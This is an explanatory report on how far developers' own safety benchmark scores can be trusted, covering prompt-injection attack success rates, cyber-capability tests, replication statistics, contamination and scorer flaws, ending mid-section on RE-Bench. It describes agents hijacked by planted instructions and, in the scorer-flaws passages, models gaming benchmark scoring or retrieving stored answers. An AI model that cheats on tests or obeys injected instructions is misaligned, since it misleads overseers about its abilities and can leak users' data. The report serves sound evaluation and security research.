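# Developers' own safety benchmark scores: how far to trust them, what to disclose, and when to require an outside test of a fixed version

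## What a safety benchmark score measures and who produces it

A safety benchmark score is a number that sums up how an AI system did on tasks chosen to reveal a risk, such as how easily an attacker can take control of it or how much it could help a criminal. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI publish many such scores whenever they release a model. Most appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe it and give its safety test results. The developer has usually run those tests itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

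Much of this testing is automated. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one in which software gives the model its tasks and grades the responses, often with a second language model as the grader. Automation makes it practical to run the same test on many models, but shared rules for doing so are still new. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance. CAISI wrote in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

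### Prompt injection and how a benchmark tests for it

A security benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures either resistance to attack or ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many resistance benchmarks cover prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. The problem is most serious for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf through tools such as email or a web browser. An agent receives its developer's instructions and outside text together and cannot always distinguish them. If a user asks an agent to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger, the agent may forward them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in someone else's content, and calls a user's own attempts to override the developer's rules "direct"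 prompt injection.

Researchers at ETH Zurich built *AgentDojo* (2024), an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how a scenario works. The agent operates in a simulated office, travel service, chat workspace or bank, and a user gives it an ordinary task. The tester has planted text in the data the agent needs for that task, directing it to do a second, harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

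### The parts of a score

A safety benchmark score depends on the model version, its settings, the harness (the software around the model during the test, such as prompts, tools and retries), the safeguards (filters, monitors and other protections), the test items, the attacker, the limit on attempts or time, and the scoring rule. A change to any of these can change the score, even if the model's name stays the same.

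A single model name can cover several versions. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model as training goes on, and it runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as Anthropic says of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Scores also depend on the model's settings, and not always in a predictable direction. Claude Opus 4.8 can run with or without "thinking", a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. In Anthropic's coding test, prompt injections succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with thinking and 17.44% without. In the browser test, the rate was higher with thinking, at 31.5% compared with 17.8% without. Readers can't correct for this difference if they know only that the model tested was Opus 4.8.

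Safeguards can change a score even more. With Anthropic's strongest browser protections switched on, the attack success rate against Opus 5 (with thinking) fell from 3.70% of attempts to zero. Defences can also make a score worse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page lists a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 0.445 on its own and between 0.17 and 0.51 with a defence, depending on which one is used. These figures are average accuracy over the benchmark's items, not attack success rates.

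In 2026 system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI reported different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on what looks like the same test. Both used attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that develops tests of AI systems' resistance to attack. Anthropic reported that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, and OpenAI reported 27.0%. The two scores could both be right, because the companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and accessed the model through the public service, while OpenAI used 1,810, some of them from a later round of collection.

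A score also depends on how the testers chose the attacks. In the public competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, the rates rose to 45% and 2.5%. A test can be fixed, with its attacks written beforehand, or adaptive, with an attacker who revises them after seeing results.

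The score also depends on the scoring rule. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the model both carried out the harmful action and kept it out of its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, so a rule that ignored concealment would have roughly doubled its score. Automatic judges add further errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are more often false alarms on the first system and more often missed successes on the second. Sometimes the model under test is also a judge. On ExploitGym, one of the cyberattack tests in Anthropic's card,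 the model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

Anyone who wants to repeat a result needs a pinned version, which means that the model, harness, safeguard configuration and test release are exactly identified and stay unchanged during the test.

### Robustness is not the same as dangerous capability

System cards contain two kinds of security score that are easy to mix up. A robustness score measures how well a system resists attack or misuse, while a dangerous-capability score measures how well it can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. A model can score high on both. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most robust model to date against prompt injection and as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step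 human guidance.

The two kinds of test also need different set-ups. Anthropic switched its safeguards off to measure the cyber capabilities of Opus 5, since filters that block requests would hide what the model can do. For prompt injection, it reported results both with and without safeguards. Too little effort in either kind of test makes a system look safer than it is, because a weak attacker misses vulnerabilities and weak elicitation (the effort made to draw out a system's strongest performance) misses dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 on simulated network attacks, gave it 100 million tokens of text per attempt and cautioned that a higher limit would probably have improved its performance.

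Nor does skill at attacking make a system hard to attack. On a test of building exploits for known browser-engine flaws, Anthropic counted 132 complete exploits by Claude Mythos 5 and none by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Yet in the browser test without safeguards, prompt injections succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and only 0.93% of those on Sonnet 5. (In the coding test the two were close, at 0.45% and 0.31%.)

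General ability is not a reliable guide to how well a model resists attacks either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a set of difficult science questions and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), but 13 models are too few to establish a link or rule one out. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, with nearly equal science scores, had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that buyers need to compare models on security as well as capability.

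### Attack success rate, per attempt and per scenario

The most common robustness score is the attack success rate. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and anyone who reports the rate must state which.

A hypothetical test has 100 scenarios with ten attack attempts at each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per scenario, which counts scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds, is also 2% if all 20 successes fall in two scenarios, but 20% if they fall in twenty different ones. A system with the first result has two serious holes that someone could perhaps patch, while a system with the second has small weaknesses spread across a fifth of the scenarios.

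Without safeguards and with thinking on, Opus 5 had nearly the same rate of successful attempts in coding (0.56%) as in computer use (0.54%), with 200 attempts per scenario in each. But the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all occurred in one of 14.

What should repeated attempts do to a low rate? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

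1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.5%, the formula gives about 5% for ten attempts and 39% for a hundred. So a rate that looks negligible can still matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day.

However, the formula gives wrong results when applied to an average rate from a benchmark. The last column below applies it to Anthropic's average rates for Opus 5 (with thinking, without safeguards).

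| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

The predictions are far too high because repeated attempts on one scenario are not independent draws from the average. They share the same task and model, and often much the same attack. If the model reliably detects the attack in a given scenario, the fiftieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Some scenarios are nearly hopeless for the attacker and others are easy. For a given average success rate, this variation can only lower the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who learns from failure raises that share, because later attempts are more likely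 to succeed than early ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle the unevenness by giving each test item its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. Under that model, the share of items on which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the simple formula implies. A small α means that many items have a success probability close to zero. From 100 attempts per item, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that an attack that did worse than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so rankings can reverse as attempts increase.

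Two attack success rates are not comparable if one test allowed more tries per item than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% counted an item as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% allowed one response per item. An attack with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

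Attack success can be measured over one attempt or several, and which rate matters more depends on the attacker. When CAISI tried five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, and it recommends counting repeated attempts wherever an attacker can make them easily. Anthropic points out that in real use, repeated attempts also raise the odds of getting caught. If a report gives both rates and the number of attempts, readers can use the rate that fits their situation.

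### Who runs the test

Hamin and Edelman point out in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that developers, users and outside evaluators all rely on test results to make decisions. These groups have different stakes in the outcome. A developer-run score comes from the company that makes or sells the system. In a commissioned test, an outside party does the work, but the developer chooses and pays that party. A test is independent only if the developer does not control its design, conduct or publication.

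The name of an outside organization in a system card doesn't show which of these applies. Gray Swan built the attack tool used in Anthropic's coding test, but Anthropic ran the test, so the score is developer-run. The UK AI Security Institute decided for itself which cyber capabilities of Opus 5 to test, and Anthropic reprinted its findings word for word. But the institute depended on Anthropic for access and received an earlier snapshot than the one Anthropic released. Developers and the UK institute helped fund the Gray Swan competition, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper about it. CAISI's hijacking tests come closer to full independence because the agency tested a Claude model already on the market, wrote new attacks with its British counterpart, and published the results itself.

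People disagree about how much a developer-run score is worth. Some would accept it as published, since the developer knows the system best and has a reputation to protect. Others would accept it only if the developer fully discloses the method, so that outsiders can look for flaws. Stricter critics would not count the score until an outside party has rerun the test on a fixed version of the system. Some security researchers argue that no fixed test can show that a system is secure, whoever runs it, because real attackers adapt their methods to the target.

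## The case for accepting developers' own scores

The best argument for accepting a developer's own score is that the developer knows the model best. It knows which prompts and settings suit the model, and it can tell a weak result from a broken test, which outsiders often can't. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that it tested several open models through the companies that host them. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and they served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own software interface and the standard one.

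Errors like these can be very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark's software cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while still reasoning, so the software graded empty answers, and letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. An engineer who had worked on Qwen would probably have spotted the problem immediately. Smaller adjustments also affect scores. CAISI used the developer's own prompt for mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

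Most of these errors lower scores, and a low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a model look safe. If an outsider's poor set-up understates what a model can do, the developer's higher score is safer to rely on.

Developers also have better access. They can run tests before release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) took only a week, but the two agencies ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. A developer can also run the same test with safeguards on and off. Outsiders need the developer's help to do that with a closed model, since the public versions have the safeguards enabled. Even CAISI, which tested several US models with their external filters disabled, did not test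 any version without the refusals trained into the model.

Some test material is hazardous, and a developer can keep it in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that full replication may be infeasible if it would expose sensitive information or company secrets, and that few outside organizations can do this work rigorously and securely. The Forum is an interested party because its members develop advanced models, but it also acknowledges that replication often uncovers coding errors and biased scoring in the original tests. Secrecy doesn't rule out every outsider, since CAISI maintains its own private set of sensitive biology questions.

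The last argument for accepting developers' scores is that a developer caught inflating them would lose credibility with customers and regulators, and any rival could expose it. This works only if somebody reruns the tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Outsiders may have tested the other models later, since anyone can download them. But nobody outside the company can rerun a test on an unreleased snapshot with its safeguards off unless the developer allows it. An inflated score is therefore least likely to be caught when only the developer can run the test, which is the situation the argument from access relies on.

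### Epoch AI's comparison of eight published scores

To see how often developers inflate their scores, Epoch AI compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond with the results of its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhD experts get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

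Epoch chose one model from each of eight developers, the best performer among those it had tested itself. The models date from 2023 to 2025. It took most of the published scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. For its own scores, Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results. It then calculated a z-score for each model:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

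The standard error estimates how far Epoch's score might be off by chance. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
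| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is close to statistically significant. Epoch concludes that most developers' scores closely match its own, which suggests that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had boosted their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one. CAISI has since reproduced the GPQA Diamond scores that two Chinese developers published in 2026, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together, these results are decent evidence that developers don't grossly inflate their GPQA Diamond scores.

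### What the comparison could have missed

Epoch's test could only have detected large differences. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Inflation would have to be larger still, roughly 5.6 to 9 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer that added three points to its score would probably have passed.

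Testing each model separately is also a poor way to detect systematic bias, which would show up in the average. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the mean gap is +0.66 points. But Mistral, which has the largest negative gap, had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Without that result, six of seven scores are higher and the mean gap is +1.14 points. If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of that mean is about 1 point, so the data are consistent with both no inflation and average inflation of 3 points. Even a real bias might have an innocent cause, because models could perform slightly worse under Epoch's settings than under the developers' own.

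A better comparison would use the fact that both sides asked the same 198 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Epoch's standard errors, separates two sources of chance variation: which questions end up in the test, and how the model happens to answer them on a given run. Epoch's standard errors include both. Yet the choice of questions can't explain a gap between two runs of the same test, and comparing results question by question removes it. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time:

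δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Here n is the number of questions, K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs on each side, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the answers vary from run to run. ω² measures how much the two sides differ in which questions are hard for their models, and is zero if both run the same model with the same settings. With 16 runs on each side and Miller's illustrative value of 1/6 for both σ² terms, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.9 points. If the developer ran the test only once, it rises to 8.4 points.

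The table's published score for Claude Opus 4.1, 74.9%, also seems to be mismatched. Anthropic's *Claude 4* gives that figure for the earlier Opus 4 without extended thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports that the newer model's GPQA Diamond score was obtained with extended thinking, and the programmer Simon Willison, who extracted the numbers from Anthropic's chart, lists it as 80.9%. Using that score would make the gap 7.7 points and z about 2.4, which is significant, and would raise the mean gap for the seven self-reported scores to 2.0 points. Epoch's 73.2% is so close to Opus 4's score without extended thinking that a difference in mode is a likelier explanation for the gap than inflation. Still, whether Opus 4.1 passes the test depends on which published score is used.

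Because Epoch AI included only one model per developer, the table also omits a known disagreement. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes different settings caused the gap, but adds that testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls randomness), which makes the cause hard to identify.

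### From science questions to security tests

A developer that wants to look good has a reason to report a high score on a science test but a low score on a test of dangerous capability or attack success, and a half-hearted test is enough to produce a low score. Epoch looked for scores that were too high on a test of ability, so its result is weak evidence about whether safety scores are too low.

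GPQA Diamond also leaves the tester few decisions, mainly the prompt and the sampling settings, because the questions and answers are fixed. When Epoch varied these settings for one of OpenAI's open models, its score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs, switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

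Security testers also have to choose what kind of attacker to simulate. In CAISI's tests, publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, even though the agency used the most effective of 31 such attacks against each model. When software kept searching for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them less well than the closed US models did. A developer could truthfully publish the first result and leave out the second.

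The choice of tasks matters just as much. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in one CAISI test, but none of the ten tasks in another that asked it to develop working exploits. Testers must also decide what counts as a success. The team behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of resistance to misuse, could not always reproduce the attack success rates in the original publications. Some studies count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require one that achieves the harmful aim. (Those rates come from research on attacks, so they are not evidence that developers misreport.)

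A gap of a few points also matters more on a security test than on a capability test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, treats two parties' scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the scale. That threshold is reasonable for GPQA Diamond, but under it attack success rates of 0.5% and 5% would count as agreeing, even though attacks succeed ten times as often at the higher rate.

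It is hard to find cases where a developer and an outsider ran the same security test on the same version of a model. The closest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both tested against Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI reported a worse score for its own model than Anthropic did. This is only weak evidence for trusting the developer, because the two companies used different sets of attacks.

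Other comparisons suggest that a developer's scores can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro put it about level with US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score, then ran tests it had committed to in advance and found the model closer to one released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 91%. On difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's selection of tests was misleading, and checking its individual scores would not have revealed that.

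An earlier DeepSeek model shows the same problem with resistance to attack. R1's published GPQA Diamond score was within 0.2 points of Epoch's, the closest match in the table. But CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading US models. R1 tried to send login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, while the US models did so in 4%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

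Sometimes a developer publishes no score to accept. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI could not compare its own findings with the developer's in those areas. Some of the missing scores would not have embarrassed Z.ai, since the model withstood public attacks well.

Outside scores vary too, so when a developer's score is higher than an outsider's, the outsider's set-up may be the reason. CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building browser exploits, with a standard error of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for the same model and benchmark. CAISI also acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in harness, prompt and token budget.

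## How a developer-run score on a public test can mislead

A developer can follow the rules of a public test exactly and still publish a misleading score. Epoch AI found that most developers' science scores match its own, but a match can't reveal a problem both runs share, such as a wrong answer key, or a result the developer left out. A score can mislead in six main ways. The developer can choose which tests to report, report the best of several runs, tune its system to the public items, train on those items by accident, rely on a faulty scorer, or set up a comparison that favours its own product. All six can happen without dishonesty, though a company could also use any of them to deceive.

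### Choosing which tests to report

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave results out. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic withheld some results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it considers them sensitive. Other gaps are harder to explain. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed two of three simulated network attacks, a kind of test it treats as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. According to AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic gave no number for the stronger Claude Opus 4 and said only that performance was "generally higher".

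Developers also choose which parts of a test to run. Anthropic ran 34 of the 40 hacking challenges in the public benchmark Cybench and four of the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench. Outside testers also make such choices. METR, the nonprofit that built RE-Bench and tests models for dangerous abilities, left out one of the seven tasks when it tested a Chinese model because, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), models often did well on that task by guessing lucky numbers. Both organizations' choices are defensible, but a different subset would have produced a different average.

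A developer's simplest option is to publish no score. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports the company's results for its own security tool and stresses that they cover all 40 of the benchmark's code repositories. It also says that most AI security tools have no published standardized results. If vendors with poor results tend not to publish them, the published scores will make the whole field look better than it is.

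### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose that attacks truly succeed against a system 5% of the time, and that a test makes one attempt on each of 200 items. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 1.54 percentage points

so a single run will usually give a result between 2% and 8%. Now suppose the developer makes ten equivalent runs and publishes the lowest. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the mean. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.) The published rate will therefore average about

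5 − 1.54 × 1.54 ≈ 2.6%

An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that successes come in whole numbers, gives 2.8%. Either way, the published rate is little more than half the true one, although the system is no safer. Error bars don't help much, because the usual 95% interval around 2.6% runs from about 0.4% to 4.8%, which would lead a careful reader to conclude that the true rate is below 5%. The understatement is smaller with fewer runs. The lower of two rates averages 4.1%, and the lowest of five averages 3.2%.

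The example assumes that chance affects every item anew in each run. If the attack instead always worked on the same ten items and never on the other 190, every run would return 5%, and the developer would gain nothing by picking the best run. Real tests fall between these two cases. The developer has more to choose from if the runs also differ in model snapshot, prompt or judge. Some of the improvement is then real, provided the developer releases the best-scoring configuration, but the rest is still luck.

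A developer-run score can mislead even when no one intends it to. An engineer who sees a surprisingly bad result will probably look for a bug and run the test again, but is less likely to do so after a surprisingly good one.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard's organizers let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4. The researchers used simulations and an experiment on the live leaderboard to show that choosing the best version inflates the rating. Several of the researchers had submitted models to the leaderboard for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticize. The Arena measures popularity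 rather than safety, so the case shows that developers select among results when the rules allow it, but not how often they do so with safety scores.

### Tuning to a public test

Once a test is public, developers can use it to find their system's weaknesses and fix them. This is ordinary engineering, but it changes what the score means. If a company trains its model to resist a list of published attacks, the attack success rate on that list will fall, but new attacks may work as well as before.

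Developers can tune a model to a test without using the test's exact items. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same kind of conversations. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering Arena users' questions, but the researchers object that readers take an Arena rating as a measure of general quality.

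### Contamination

Contamination means test items or their answers are in the model's training data, or the model can access them during the test. It can happen without developers knowing, because they train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet.

EVMbench, a recent example from security, measures how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits and a score of 71.0% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.3-Codex on exploiting them. Other accounts cite 120 vulnerabilities and a top score of 72.2%, so the size of the test varies by version.

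Most of the smart contract flaws in EVMbench came from public audit competitions, whose reports anyone can read. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, compared the dates of those audits with the models' training cutoffs. It concluded that the best-performing models' training data "likely" included the vulnerability reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test so that models can't look up the answers, but they may still reproduce answers from their training data. It also includes a marker string so that developers can filter the benchmark out of future training data, but this doesn't help with models already trained on the reports.

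OpenZeppelin inferred exposure from dates and did not show that any model had memorized an answer. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) also estimates that about 36 of the 40 repositories date from before August 2025, but it adds a test on 22 real thefts that happened after all the tested models were released. In 110 attempts, no agent carried out a complete exploit.

That result may reflect memorization, but the new test was also harder. Agents got no hints and had to gather information from a copy of the live blockchain and make a profit. The results for finding flaws point away from memorization. The best agent on the new cases found 65% of the flaws, compared with 47.5% for the best agent on the old ones. The new cases had only one flaw each, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Contamination may have inflated the EVMbench scores, but neither audit shows by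 how much.

A cleaner check for memorization changes the questions but keeps their type the same. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 this way on GPQA Diamond, using reworded questions and 18 questions that the benchmark's creators had never published. The model did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals and around 10% better on the unpublished ones, so METR concluded that memorization did not explain its score. But with only 18 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 60% right is more than 11 points, so the check could have missed a moderate amount of contamination.

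### Flaws in the scorer

Even a model that has never seen the test can get a misleading score if the answer key is wrong. OpenZeppelin's researchers reviewed the EVMbench audits from after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorized. They found that at least four entries listed as high-severity vulnerabilities could not be exploited, because the code already prevented the attack described. An agent therefore scores higher if it wrongly reports these entries than if it correctly leaves them out.

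Four of 120 items are worth just over 3 points, which is enough to change the order of close competitors. Second and fourth place in Peng and colleagues' detection ranking are only 2.5 points apart. The error rate in the rest of the benchmark is unknown. If Peng and colleagues' dates are right, OpenZeppelin reviewed only about a tenth of the repositories, and all four faulty entries concern code for a single blockchain, Tempo. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, because it sells human audits and is developing AI tools, but its objections are specific enough for any expert to check against the code.

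The opposite error is possible too. OpenAI acknowledges that the scorer can't distinguish a false alarm from a real discovery when an agent reports a flaw that the human auditors did not list.

Scoring flaws are common in tests of AI agents. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) reports on a review of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven (not necessarily the same ones) had scoring that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. One used a language model as a judge that could treat 45 + 8 as equal to 63.

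A team at UC Berkeley built an agent that exploited weaknesses in the scoring software of eight influential benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. This doesn't mean that any developer obtained its published scores in this way.

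Models sometimes cheat without anyone asking them to. According to Buntz, METR found in 2025 that some models gamed the scoring in every run of certain RE-Bench tasks. By reading some of the transcripts, Anthropic discovered that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had "solved" one hacking challenge by finding the answer stored on the machine. A developer that looked only at the totals would have reported the success in good faith.

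### Favourable comparisons

Readers often compare a developer's score with its competitors' scores. The developer usually chooses which competitors to include and which harness and settings to use for them. It may give its own model a better set-up, even unintentionally.

OpenAI generally ran each model in EVMbench with its maker's harness. This makes it hard to separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's, though the choice seems fair. Peng and colleagues ran three models in several harnesses, and an open-source harness beat the makers' own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. More reasoning effort also did not always raise scores. GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher on exploitation at its low reasoning setting than at its highest.

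The choice of competitor made a larger difference. Google's only entry in EVMbench was Gemini 3 Pro, which found 16.7% of the vulnerabilities. Peng and colleagues tested its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 35.0% or 37.5%, depending on its tools. The comparison went out of date on February 19, 2026, when Google released the newer model, one day after OpenAI published the benchmark. Given that timing, the use of the older model doesn't suggest that OpenAI chose a weak competitor.

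### Which way the errors point

Some errors in safety scores can go in either direction, but a weak attacker or weak elicitation always makes a system look safer. The result of a weak test is therefore best read as the minimum the system can be made to do. A model that breaks into a network despite a poor set-up can certainly do so with a good one, but a failure with a poor set-up is much weaker evidence that the model can't break in.

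Contamination and tuning can bias a score in either direction. A model that has trained on a test's attacks will look more secure than it is, while one that has memorized the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is. Overstating the danger errs on the side of caution when the score informs a decision about safeguards, but it misleads a customer who wants to buy a tool for finding flaws.

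Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. Meta once published low scores on a set of cyberattack tests and concluded that language models, as they stood, were unlikely to disrupt the field. According to AI Lab Watch, when other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason before answering and use tools, its score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch objects that Meta's low scores were no evidence either way, though it doesn't think the model was actually dangerous.

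The number of attempts also affects the score. Google DeepMind's score on one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. This made the result more realistic, because someone who misuses a model can also try several times. In that respect it differs from the similar-looking best-of-several trick that halved the attack success rate in the earlier example.

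### The RE-Bench disagreement of 2025

In 2025, critics cited RE-Bench scores as evidence that Anthropic's elicitation was weak. A score of 0 on a RE-Bench task matches the starting solution, and 1 matches a human expert's. AI Lab Watch reported that Anthropic got 0.21 with the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a subset of the tasks, while METR got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic got 0.24 with the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

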